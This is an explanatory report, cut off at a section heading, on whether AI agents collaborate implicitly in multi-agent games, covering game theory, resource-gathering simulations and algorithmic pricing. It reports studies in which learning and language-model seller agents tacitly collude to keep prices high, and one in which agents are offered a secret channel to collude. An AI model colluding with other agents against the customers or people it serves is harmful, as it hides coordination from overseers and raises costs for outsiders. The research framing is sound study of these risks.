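# Whether AI agents collaborate implicitly in multi-agent games, and how game design and the mix of participants affect it

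## What is implicit collaboration, and when does game theory expect it?

Implicit collaboration is joint action that benefits all the agents taking part, although nobody told them to act together and they made no explicit agreement. An agent here is a program that observes a situation, chooses among actions and receives a reward or score for the result. Such programs now set prices, place bids, gather resources in simulated worlds and play bargaining games, often against other such programs. Sometimes they compete for what is available, and sometimes they share it, take turns or avoid interfering with each other, though their builders didn't ask them to. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, were studying when people and firms behave like this long before AI agents existed. Researchers who study AI agents have adopted most of their games and much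 of their vocabulary.

Suppose two agents harvest the same orchard, where fruit grows back only if some is left on the trees. Each agent has learned that when it strips the trees, the other does too, so both now leave enough fruit for the next season. This is implicit collaboration, though several other kinds of behavior can look much the same to an observer.

An explicit agreement is the easiest to distinguish from implicit collaboration. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered an agent a secret message channel, which it could refuse or accept by naming a partner. The channel opened only if the partner also consented, so the pair had an explicit agreement regardless of what they did afterwards.

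Tacit collusion is implicit collaboration that harms outsiders. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that seller agents with no explicit way to coordinate can drift into strategies that keep prices high, which benefits them at their customers' expense. Yet the sellers may treat each other exactly as the two harvesters do, each holding back because the other does. A researcher who looks only at the agents' own scores will miss the harm to customers. The survey *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) lists collusion among the possible harms of making agents better at cooperating.

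Agents may also do the same thing because they are built alike, which is called correlated behaviour. If two copies of a delivery robot meet in a corridor and each keeps to its left, they pass without trouble, which looks like courtesy. But if a robot that keeps right replaces one copy, the remaining copy still keeps left, and the two collide repeatedly. The natural test is to change what one agent does and see whether the other changes in response. In a single-round game, the experimenter has to change what the agent believes about its partner instead, which is a weaker test.

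### The standard games

A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, and the usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

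| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and both players end with 1 when they could each have had 3. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

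The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of *n* players decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. The rules multiply the pot by a factor *r* and divide it equally among all *n* players, including those who put in nothing, so each unit returns *r/n* to the giver. When *r* is between 1 and *n*, each unit given increases the group's total but leaves the giver with less. Suppose four players have 10 units each and *r* = 2. If all give everything, each ends with 20, and if nobody gives, each keeps 10. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15 each. If *r* stays at 2, a larger group weakens the incentive to give, because the giver's return on each unit falls from 0.5 with four players to 0.2 with ten.

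The stag hunt poses a different difficulty. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two hunters get 1 each if both go for the stag, a hunter who settles for a hare gets 0, and one who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who goes for the stag, but each has to be fairly confident that the other will go for it. If *p* is the chance that the other does, going for the stag has an expected payoff of *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), which beats the 0 from hunting hares only when *p* exceeds about 0.55. An agent that fails to cooperate in an experiment may therefore be greedy or may only doubt its partner, and these two problems have different remedies.

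Most games leave some room for collaboration. Dafoe and colleagues point out that pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, is mostly limited to two-player games. With three players, some pair can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third, which is also how collusion becomes a problem in competitive games.

### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, the same players meet more than once, so they can respond to each other's earlier moves. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can represent the player's patience or the probability that there is a next round. In the second case, the game lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average.

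Now let the other player follow a rule known as grim trigger. It cooperates until its partner defects once, and from then on it defects for ever. A player facing this rule can cooperate throughout and earn

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*),

or it can defect at once, take 5, and live with mutual defection afterwards:

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperation does at least as well as defection when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, or *d* ≥ 0.5. At *d* = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection 5.67, so the player defects. At *d* = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9, so the player cooperates. The one-off gain from defecting is the same in both cases, but defecting puts more future payoff at risk when *d* is higher.

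The threshold is the extra payoff from the first defection (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoff from that defection and the punishment payoff (5 − 1), so it depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 9, cooperation requires *d* ≥ 0.75. If it stays at 5 but mutual defection yields 0, cooperation requires only *d* ≥ 0.4.

The threshold also depends on the other player's rule. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so it forgives a defection once the partner cooperates again. A partner can exploit this by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − *d*²) in total. Steady cooperation is worth at least as much only when *d* is at least 2/3. So at *d* = 0.6, a self-interested partner would keep cooperating with grim trigger but not with tit-for-tat. Forgiveness is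 still useful, because a single mistaken defection permanently ends cooperation with grim trigger.

This argument fails when players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates this result but acknowledges that experiments and anecdotes suggest people often cooperate when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation the paper discusses is that players are uncertain about each other. If there is a small chance that the other player would reward cooperation and punish defection even against its own interest, a perfectly selfish player has reason to cooperate for a while.

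### The folk theorem

According to the folk theorem, repetition can also support nearly every other outcome. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it defends itself as well as it can. In the table above, the floor is 1, because a player that always defects never gets less. In an infinitely repeated game, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its floor can arise in a Nash equilibrium, provided the players discount the future little enough. The proof generalizes grim trigger. Everyone follows the planned pattern, and if a player departs from it, the others hold that player to its floor from then on.

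A threat to punish is hard to believe if punishing would hurt the punishers. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat, in which players fall back on an equilibrium of the one-shot game. No player gains by deviating from that equilibrium alone, so the threat is credible, but it can only support outcomes that are better for everyone than the fallback. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that credible threats can also support the full range of outcomes. With two players, punishing for a limited time is enough. With more, they add a condition on the payoffs that lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment.

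Even the small game in the table above has a wide range of equilibria. At *d* = 0.8, they include permanent cooperation, permanent defection, and an arrangement in which the players take turns exploiting each other. In another equilibrium, one player defects every third round while the other always cooperates, and their payoffs average about 3.67 and 2. The second player does better to keep cooperating if any defection of its own would set off permanent defection.

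The folk theorem is therefore nearly useless for predicting what players will do. It identifies which outcomes could last once established, but it gives no reason to expect the fair outcome over the lopsided one, or either of them over mutual defection. Which outcome occurs must depend on something other than the payoffs, such as a detail of the world that draws every player's attention, the history of play, or who the other players are. The theorem also assumes that players can observe what the others did, which the designer of a virtual world can allow or prevent.

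### Routes to collaboration without an agreement

One route to implicit collaboration is a conditional strategy such as grim trigger or tit-for-tat. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton combined a model of evolution with a computer tournament of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity can start among players who do not cooperate, do well against a wide range of other strategies, and resist being displaced once it is established. Dafoe and colleagues attribute tit-for-tat's success partly to how easily a partner can predict its next move. Players do not have to understand how reciprocity works, because evolution or trial and error can produce it.

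Players can also collaborate implicitly without any shared history, by using a focal point. This is an option that players choose without talking because each expects the others to find it obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In one chapter, *Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War*, Schelling (1980) describes puzzles he gave to what he calls an unscientific sample. Asked to meet a stranger in New York with no place arranged, more than half picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Asked to divide $100 by writing down claims that could total no more than $100, 36 of 40 people wrote $50.

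His more informative cases involve a conflict of interest. In one, two players each call heads or tails. If both call heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2, and if both call tails, the prizes are reversed. If their calls differ, which happens if each goes for the $3, neither gets anything. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's. Most B's accepted the smaller prize, apparently because they expected the A's to call heads and to count on them to do the same.

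Small changes in what the players see can move a focal point. Schelling found that a map with many houses and one crossroads sent people to the crossroads, while a map with many crossroads and one house sent most of them to the house. When two people had to share a $25 tax without talking, and knew that their incomes were $100 and $150, most chose a $10–$15 split. When he added family sizes and spending habits but left the arithmetic unchanged, most went back to equal shares. The mix of players matters too. Schelling suspected that people chose Grand Central partly because he had asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, and he thought only players versed in mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. The samples are tiny and the method is informal, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the shifts between versions are hard to explain by payoffs.

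The third route is reasoning from similarity, in which a player cooperates because it expects a player like itself to reach the same decision.

### The agents, and what a designer can vary

Game theory usually assumes that players know the payoffs and work out their best response. AI agents choose their moves in other ways. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that brought more reward. It does not need to know the payoffs in advance, and it may have no explicit model of the other player, but its habits come to fit whatever the other player tends to do. When several agents learn at once, each one's progress changes the problem the others face. They can also miss a cooperative outcome that would have been stable once reached. Dafoe and colleagues think that reaching such an outcome is often harder than maintaining it, because agents that have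 never cooperated have no experience to suggest that cooperating would benefit them.

In self-play, an agent trains with and against copies of itself. This gives it an unlimited supply of equally strong opponents, all of which share its habits.

A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that reads the state of a game as text and chooses actions. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments, each agent receives the rules and what its player can see, then returns a move with a written reason. It gets no further training for the game, so it relies on what it learned from human writing and its developer's later tuning, very likely including accounts of the prisoner's dilemma.

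The designer of a game for such agents can change the world, the rewards and rules, and the participants. The world includes how much there is to gather, how many players there are, how far apart they stand and what they can see of each other. The rewards and rules determine the temptation to defect, the return *r/n* on a contribution, the means of punishment and the chance of meeting again. Huang and colleagues show how to separate the effects of such influences. They keep the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and change only features of the interaction, such as the mix of agents, the incentives or who can message whom, so a difference in behaviour must come from the feature they changed.

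Of the three, the participants are the easiest to overlook, because changing them can change the result even when the rules stay the same. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers, who can assert themselves just by inching forward at an intersection.

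## How do scarcity, space and the number of players in a virtual world change what learning agents do?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing one of two moves. In a virtual world, an agent cooperates or acts selfishly through a series of actions, such as stepping, turning, picking up an apple or firing a beam, so an observer has to watch many of them to tell which it is doing. The agent also has to learn how to carry out a cooperative or selfish plan while it is still learning which earns more reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind built two games of this kind, which they called sequential social dilemmas. Researchers were still testing newer agents in these games or close relatives of them in 2025 and 2026.

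A virtual world has no payoff table, so Leibo and colleagues estimated one. They trained some agents under conditions that made them cooperative and others under conditions that made them selfish, paired them in every combination, and averaged the rewards. This gives four numbers: *R* for each of two cooperators, *P* for each of two defectors, *T* for a defector facing a cooperator, and *S* for that cooperator. The world is a social dilemma if *R* is greater than both *P* and *S*, 2*R* is greater than *T* + *S*, and players have at least one motive to defect. The motive is greed if *T* is greater than *R*, and fear if *P* is greater than *S*. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while the stag hunt has only fear. The method requires some judgment, because agents can be more or less aggressive and the researchers have to decide how aggressive an agent must be to count as a defector.

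### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a small grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. The measure of aggression is how often an agent fires while both are in play.

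The agents were trained with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action from what the agent currently sees. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one. Each agent had its own network and treated the other as part of its surroundings, so neither reasoned about what the other was learning.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples were scarcer and when removals lasted longer. The paper calls the removal time the "cost of conflict", but it is the victim who loses that time, while the attacker gets longer alone with the apples. The results appear as plots with few numbers, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

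Peaceful behavior in a world with plenty of apples is weak evidence of collaboration. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, that agent gains nothing by removing the other, so it can look considerate even if it ignores the other completely.

Wolfpack, in which two agents play wolves chasing a prey, is a better example. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. The wolves made more joint captures when the researchers raised the reward for a joint capture relative to a lone one, or widened the distance within which a wolf counts as present. The wolves developed two methods. They either met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it. The waiting wolf's behaviour depends on where its partner is, unlike that of two agents picking apples in a full field.

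*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering, at every level of scarcity, but hunted together more in Wolfpack. The effects were opposite even though both games can be prisoner's dilemmas by their estimated payoffs. The proposed explanation is that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt takes more skill than hunting alone. A payoff table can't represent this difference in difficulty.

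In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave the future more weight defected more, whereas patience favours cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this happens in Gathering because an attacker loses time while it aims and collects the extra apples afterwards. The game does not guarantee that the victim will later retaliate, as a player using grim trigger would. The folk theorem's condition that players be patient therefore does not help predict what these learners will do.

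### Commons Harvest and the uses of exclusion

Agents in Gathering can fight over the apples but can't destroy the supply. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) uses a game in which they can, which later researchers call Commons Harvest. An empty spot can grow a new apple only if other apples remain within two squares. The chance per step is 1% with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with five or more, so a spot takes about 10 steps on average to refill with five apples nearby and about 100 with one. Once a patch is bare, it stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

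An agent playing alone learned to harvest without ruining the orchard, which was in its interest because it alone would suffer from any damage. Groups did much worse. At first the agents moved at random, and the orchard stayed healthy because they found few apples. As they got better at finding them, they began stripping the orchard in every game, after about 900 episodes. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random, and the trees were bare about halfway through an episode.

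The group failed because each agent had learned to harvest well. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole reward, while everyone shares the loss of future apples. If it leaves the apple, another agent will probably take it, so one agent's restraint doesn't save the patch. An agent learning by trial and error has little chance to discover that the patch would survive if every agent held back.

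After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. This happened because agents were removing each other from the game, not because they were holding back. Each agent had a beam, and one hit removed its target for 25 steps. Agents first learned to use the beam when apples were scarce and later used it even when there were plenty. With several agents out of the game at any time, fewer picked apples, and the trees could recover. In a version without the beam, agents frequently exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. A researcher who measured only the harvest could easily mistake this fighting for collaboration.

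Perolat and colleagues next gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve. That agent drove the others out of a small part of the map and harvested it sustainably. It earned more than the other agents, which mostly exhausted the rest of the orchard. Because it kept the others out, it was in the same position as the agent that played alone, receiving both the benefits and the harm of its own harvesting.

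Walls made it easier for agents to keep others out. When all twelve agents had beams and each region of the orchard had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up on a map with equally rich regions, but never did where one region was richer. Extra entrances or no walls removed the advantage of learning first. Guarding territory can thus protect a shared resource, but it does so by excluding other agents.

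In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt these worlds for a newer learning method, proximal policy optimisation, which improves an agent's behaviour in small steps. They compared an open orchard with two walled layouts. They also varied how much agents benefited from each other's rewards, which helps to show the walls' effect. The table gives the average returns.

| Layout | Each agent gets only its own reward | Another agent's reward counts a quarter as much as one's own | All agents share one reward |
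|---|---|---|---|
| Open orchard | 67 | 70 | 420 |
| Two rooms, one entrance each | 71 | 191 | 338 |
| Two rooms, two entrances each | 69 | 136 | 342 |

The walls made almost no difference to the total for purely self-interested agents. When agents had a small stake in each other's success, those in rooms with one entrance did nearly three times as well as those in the open. In the open orchard, one defector among cooperators hurt everyone badly by taking the last apples the others had left. When each room had one entrance, it took more than one defector to do serious damage, because a defector that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other.

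Walls did little for self-interested agents in *SocialJax* but mattered much more in the study by Perolat and colleagues. The two teams measured different things, and walls can make agents' shares less equal without changing the total. The main training runs in *SocialJax* also used one neural network for all the agents, which may make it harder for one agent to take over a room while the rest learn to stay out.

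### Cleanup

Agents in Cleanup cooperate by doing work, rather than by holding back as they do in Commons Harvest. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) placed five agents in a world with an apple field and a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water until it covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing at the 40% limit. Each game starts just past that point, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans. An apple is worth 1 point, and cleaning earns nothing. An agent can also fine another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 point from the agent that imposes the fine.

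If enough others are cleaning, an agent in Cleanup does best by staying in the field and eating. But if all five agents reason or learn this way, there are no apples. Ordinary learners failed to find good outcomes in both Cleanup and the version of the harvest game used by Hughes and colleagues. The researchers explain that the agents have to settle into a workable pattern as a group, and each has to connect what it does now with effects that come much later. Cleanup's layout makes the second task harder, because an agent at the water is far from the apples its work produces, and others are likely to eat them first. When the researchers changed the rewards to penalize agents for being ahead of others, successful groups had two regular cleaners.

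Newer learners did no better when each received only its own rewards. In *SocialJax*, such agents scored 0 in Cleanup, compared with 970 for agents that shared one reward. Apples grow in that version only if at least three agents clean. An agent that cleans alone sees no result, so it has nothing to learn from. This is an extreme case of the difficulty that Dafoe and colleagues see in reaching cooperation for the first time.

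Agents also have different motives to defect in the two worlds. Guo and colleagues found that an agent in the harvest game did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but better by defecting if some of them defected. The motive there was fear that others would defect, as in the stag hunt. In Cleanup the motive was greed, because an agent gained by defecting once enough others were cleaning. Assuring agents that the others will cooperate might therefore be enough to sustain a harvest, but it could encourage free riding in Cleanup.

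### Three players and one winner

When three players compete for a single prize, two of them can gain by uniting against the third. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) asked whether learning agents would form such alliances. They define an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma between two players when everyone else's strategies are fixed. Of 1,000 randomly sampled three-player games with two actions each, 54% contained one.

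Their game Odd One Out shows how learning goes wrong. Three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two wins a prize of 1. If all three choose alike, each gets 1/3. Suppose one player always chooses heads. If the other two must play heads with the same probability, their best choice is three-quarters, which earns them an average of 3/8 each.

For either of these two players, let *p* be the chance that its partner plays heads. Playing tails wins the prize whenever the partner plays heads, so it is worth *p*. Playing heads earns 1/3 when the partner also plays heads and nothing otherwise, so it is worth *p*/3. Tails is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero. Both learners move towards tails until they always choose it, and the stubborn player then wins every time as the odd one out, even though each learner improved its own play against the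 other at every stage.

In a companion game called Matching, the odd one out loses and the other two players split the prize. Two learners could both oppose the stubborn player and get 1/2 each, but a learner that opposes it alone gets nothing. Learners therefore end up copying the stubborn player and settling for 1/3. Fear of opposing alone prevents the alliance here, rather than greed as in Odd One Out.

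The same researchers then tried a longer game, Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player must either give one of its original chips to another player or throw it away. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips wins 1 point, and players who tie for first share it. If everyone throws away all their chips, each player gets 1/3. Two players who give chips to each other will beat the third and get 1/2 each, but a player that gives first has no guarantee of getting anything back.

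Three ordinary learners soon stopped giving and ended in a three-way draw. The researchers then replaced one with a simple program that copied whatever the first learner did. The first learner discovered that the program returned its gifts, and the pair reached a two-way draw that left the third player with nothing. The learner could use reciprocity with a partner that already reciprocated, but three learners starting from scratch didn't develop it.

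Hughes and colleagues also added a way to make contracts. At each step, a player could name a partner, the action it wanted and the action it promised in return. If two players made matching offers, the game forced both to do what they had promised. Two learners with access to contracts consistently beat a third without it. When all three had access, they competed for deals and threw away fewer chips.

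In a softer version, players could break a contract but were fined 1 point if they hadn't kept their promise within six steps. This was harder to learn because early in training the agents acted almost at random and broke most promises. They would have learned never to sign anything, so the researchers had to push them into offering randomly chosen contracts. The agents first signed deals to throw chips away and only later signed deals to exchange them. Contracts are explicit agreements, so neither version is an example of implicit collaboration, but the result for the excluded player is the same as when the learner and the copying program swapped chips without a contract.

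Some alliances need much less trust. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) analyses two players who each divide a limited budget among several contests against a common adversary. In some of these games, one player can give the other part of its budget and leave both better off. The giver doesn't depend on a later favour, so it avoids the problem that the learners in Gifting failed to solve. The analysis is purely mathematical, and whether learning agents would find these transfers remains untested.

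### Do the effects carry over to other agents and worlds?

Unlike the learners described so far, language-model agents can read about a dilemma and reason about it. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in extended versions of Commons Harvest and Cleanup. Five copies of one model played together for five trials of up to 400 steps each. They couldn't send messages, and they had to discover some of the rules, such as which tools removed which waste. Each agent kept notes from one trial to the next.

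Every team eventually exhausted the orchard. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol clearly outscored a scripted agent that ate apples as fast as it could. In the cleaning game, fewer and fewer agents did the work as the trials went on. The strongest model discussed the dilemma in its own notes but still exhausted the resource or let others exploit it, which shows that recognising a dilemma is not enough to escape it. Each model faced only three configurations of each world, and the hidden rules made the task harder, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such teams would fail in a familiar world.

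The researchers also put five different models in the same world. A single cooperative agent could keep the water clean by doing the cleaning that the others neglected, though this lowered its own score. It couldn't save the orchard, because the others could take any apples it left on the trees.

Some other recent results need more careful interpretation because a language model writes the agents' programs in advance. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses this approach in Cleanup and a game like Gathering. It describes the resulting cooperation as a product of joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium among self-interested agents, although short-sighted programs can still recreate the dilemma. When a language model designs every player for the good of the group, it has already solved much of the problem that separate learners face. Rules can also differ between versions of the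 same game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), agents lose 1 point each time they clean, while the 2018 version had no such penalty, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

The effect of scarcity in Gathering depends on the beam, which lets an agent profit from a rival's absence. Scarcity worked differently in *The Energy Society* (2026), where language-model agents earn energy by doing jobs and spend it when they deliberate. When the jobs on offer were cut from 12 to 6 per round, the larger models stayed active for less time, but three small models stayed active throughout. Two of these small models became more efficient in the cooperative setting, possibly because they had fewer jobs to consider and spent less energy choosing. The results suggest that a designer can't assume scarcity will hurt all agents equally. They measure survival and efficiency, so they don't show whether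 the agents became more or less willing to help each other.

The layout of resources also affects language-model agents, but whether it leads them to collaborate is less clear. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a world with two concentrations of resources, where agents formed separate groups around them. Members of a group sometimes moved in the same direction at the same time. This could be coordination, but agents that run on the same model and see similar surroundings might also move alike without coordinating. Behaviour also varied by model. Once they had plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

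Adding players can make cooperation harder by reducing what each player gets back from its own contribution. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told language models to be either collective or selfish, then had them write strategies for a public goods game and two other group dilemmas. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned more, with groups of 4 and of 64. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the players' total payoff was low. Their public goods game doubles contributions, so a player in a group of 64 gets back only about 0.03 of each unit it gives. Players also see only how many others cooperated in the last round, so they can't single out a player who didn't cooperate for punishment.

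Population size may hardly matter when adding agents leaves the payoffs unchanged. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares populations on grids of 30 by 30, 40 by 40 and 50 by 50 squares, with the same payoffs and one neural network controlling all the agents. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more, in almost the same way on all three grids. A designer who wants to predict the effect of adding players should therefore first work out whether the new players will bring their own resources or share the existing ones.

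## Do agents that set prices or place bids collude without being told to?

A seller in a market only has to name a price, which is simpler than what an agent does in Gathering or Cleanup. Researchers can also calculate what each seller earns at every combination of prices, so they don't have to decide how much beam-firing counts as defection. Most of the disagreement in this field is about why competing sellers hold back from cutting prices, which is harder to find out.

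### The pricing game and the profit index

Most of the experiments use a version of the Bertrand game, in which sellers choose prices at the same time and customers then decide what to buy. In the simplest version, all sellers offer the same product and the cheapest one makes every sale. If two sellers each pay 10 for the product and charge 15, either could take the whole market by charging 14.99, and the other could then take it back by charging 14.98. In equilibrium the price is about 10 and nobody makes a profit.

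Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a gentler version that many later researchers have adopted. The products differ a little, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses some of its customers but not all of them. Each unit costs a seller 1. If the two sellers charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from the first is

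e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1],

where the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing.

With 100 potential customers, both sellers charge about 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium, and each earns about 22.3. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 on each. But if both sellers charge 1.92 and one then cuts its price to 1.65, its profit rises to about 41 and the other's falls to about 20. The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma with many possible prices instead of two moves. As before, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if the weight *d* on the next round is at least (41 − 33.75)/(41 − 22.3), or about 0.39.

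The profit index places the sellers' actual profit between these two benchmarks:

index = (actual profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

The index is 0 when the sellers earn what they would in the Nash equilibrium and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. For example, a later version of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that two sellers running on GPT-5.2 earned 27.19 each on average. The Nash equilibrium profit was 22.29 each and the monopoly profit 33.75, so their index is (27.19 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43.

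A high index doesn't prove collusion, because it measures only the result. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) uses the same market with 33 possible prices, where sellers that pick prices at random score 0.38. They earn more than competitive sellers simply because most of the available prices are above the competitive level.

### What Q-learning sellers learn

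Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program. It is a simpler relative of the deep Q-learning used in Gathering, with a table in place of the neural network. The table has a row for every situation the seller can be in and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate, *Q*, of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

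new *Q* = (1 − *h*) × old *Q* + *h* × (*r* + *d* × best *Q* in the new situation).

Here *r* is the profit just earned, *d* is the weight on the next period, and *h* is the learning rate, which controls how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose *h* is 0.15, *d* is 0.95 and the old estimate is 600. The seller earns 33.75 and arrives in a situation where the highest estimate is 620. The value based on this experience is 33.75 + 0.95 × 620 = 622.75, so the estimate moves 15% of the way from 600 to 622.75, to about 603.4.

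In the main experiment, two sellers each chose from 15 possible prices, and a situation was defined by the prices both had charged in the previous period. Each seller's table therefore had 3,375 cells, one for each price in each of 225 situations. Because the table has separate rows for a rival that charged a high price and a rival that undercut, a seller can learn to respond differently to each. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They were given no information about demand, couldn't send messages, and weren't told to collude.

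The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across these combinations and was 0.85 in the setting they studied most closely. In about half the sessions in that setting, each seller's final strategy was an exact best response to the other's. On average, the sellers gave up only about 0.2% of the profit available to them, so an opponent could have gained very little by exploiting their mistakes.

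Calvano and colleagues also tested the programs in conditions where collusion should be impossible. When they lowered *d* to 0.35, just below the grim-trigger threshold, the index fell to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of this could come from the price list, which doesn't include the exact equilibrium price. Sellers that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, also earned little more than competitive profits. Patience therefore helped these sellers collude, as the theory of repeated games predicts, although it made the agents in Gathering more aggressive.

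With middling settings, the sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years if each period lasted a few minutes. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but the programs would then face unfamiliar rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers that had learned in different sessions, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level.

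### Forcing a price cut

To find out why the sellers didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller, after learning had finished, to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other seller kept following its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own in the next period.

On average, the other seller responded by cutting its price too. Both prices then climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the discounted profits of the seller that made it by 3% to 4% on average. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. After a small cut, both sellers went on to charge less than the initial cut price, which a simple drift back to a resting point would not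 explain.

None of the sellers learned grim trigger, under which a single price cut made while experimenting would have ended cooperation permanently. They learned strategies similar to tit-for-tat, but with a punishment that lasts several periods and then fades.

A price cut in reply to a rival's cut isn't always a punishment. A seller that looks only one period ahead will also lower its price when a rival does, because that is now its most profitable choice. In this market, it would cut about 0.04 for every 0.10 its rival cut. Arslan and colleagues subtracted this ordinary reaction from their learning sellers' replies and found that it accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment when the rival could see the cut.

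In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two sellers that always chose the best reply to each other's last price would have gradually lowered their prices to 1.47 and kept them there. Prices instead climbed back to 1.78, so the recovery depends on something the sellers learned about each other, even if part of the initial cut does not.

### High prices without threats

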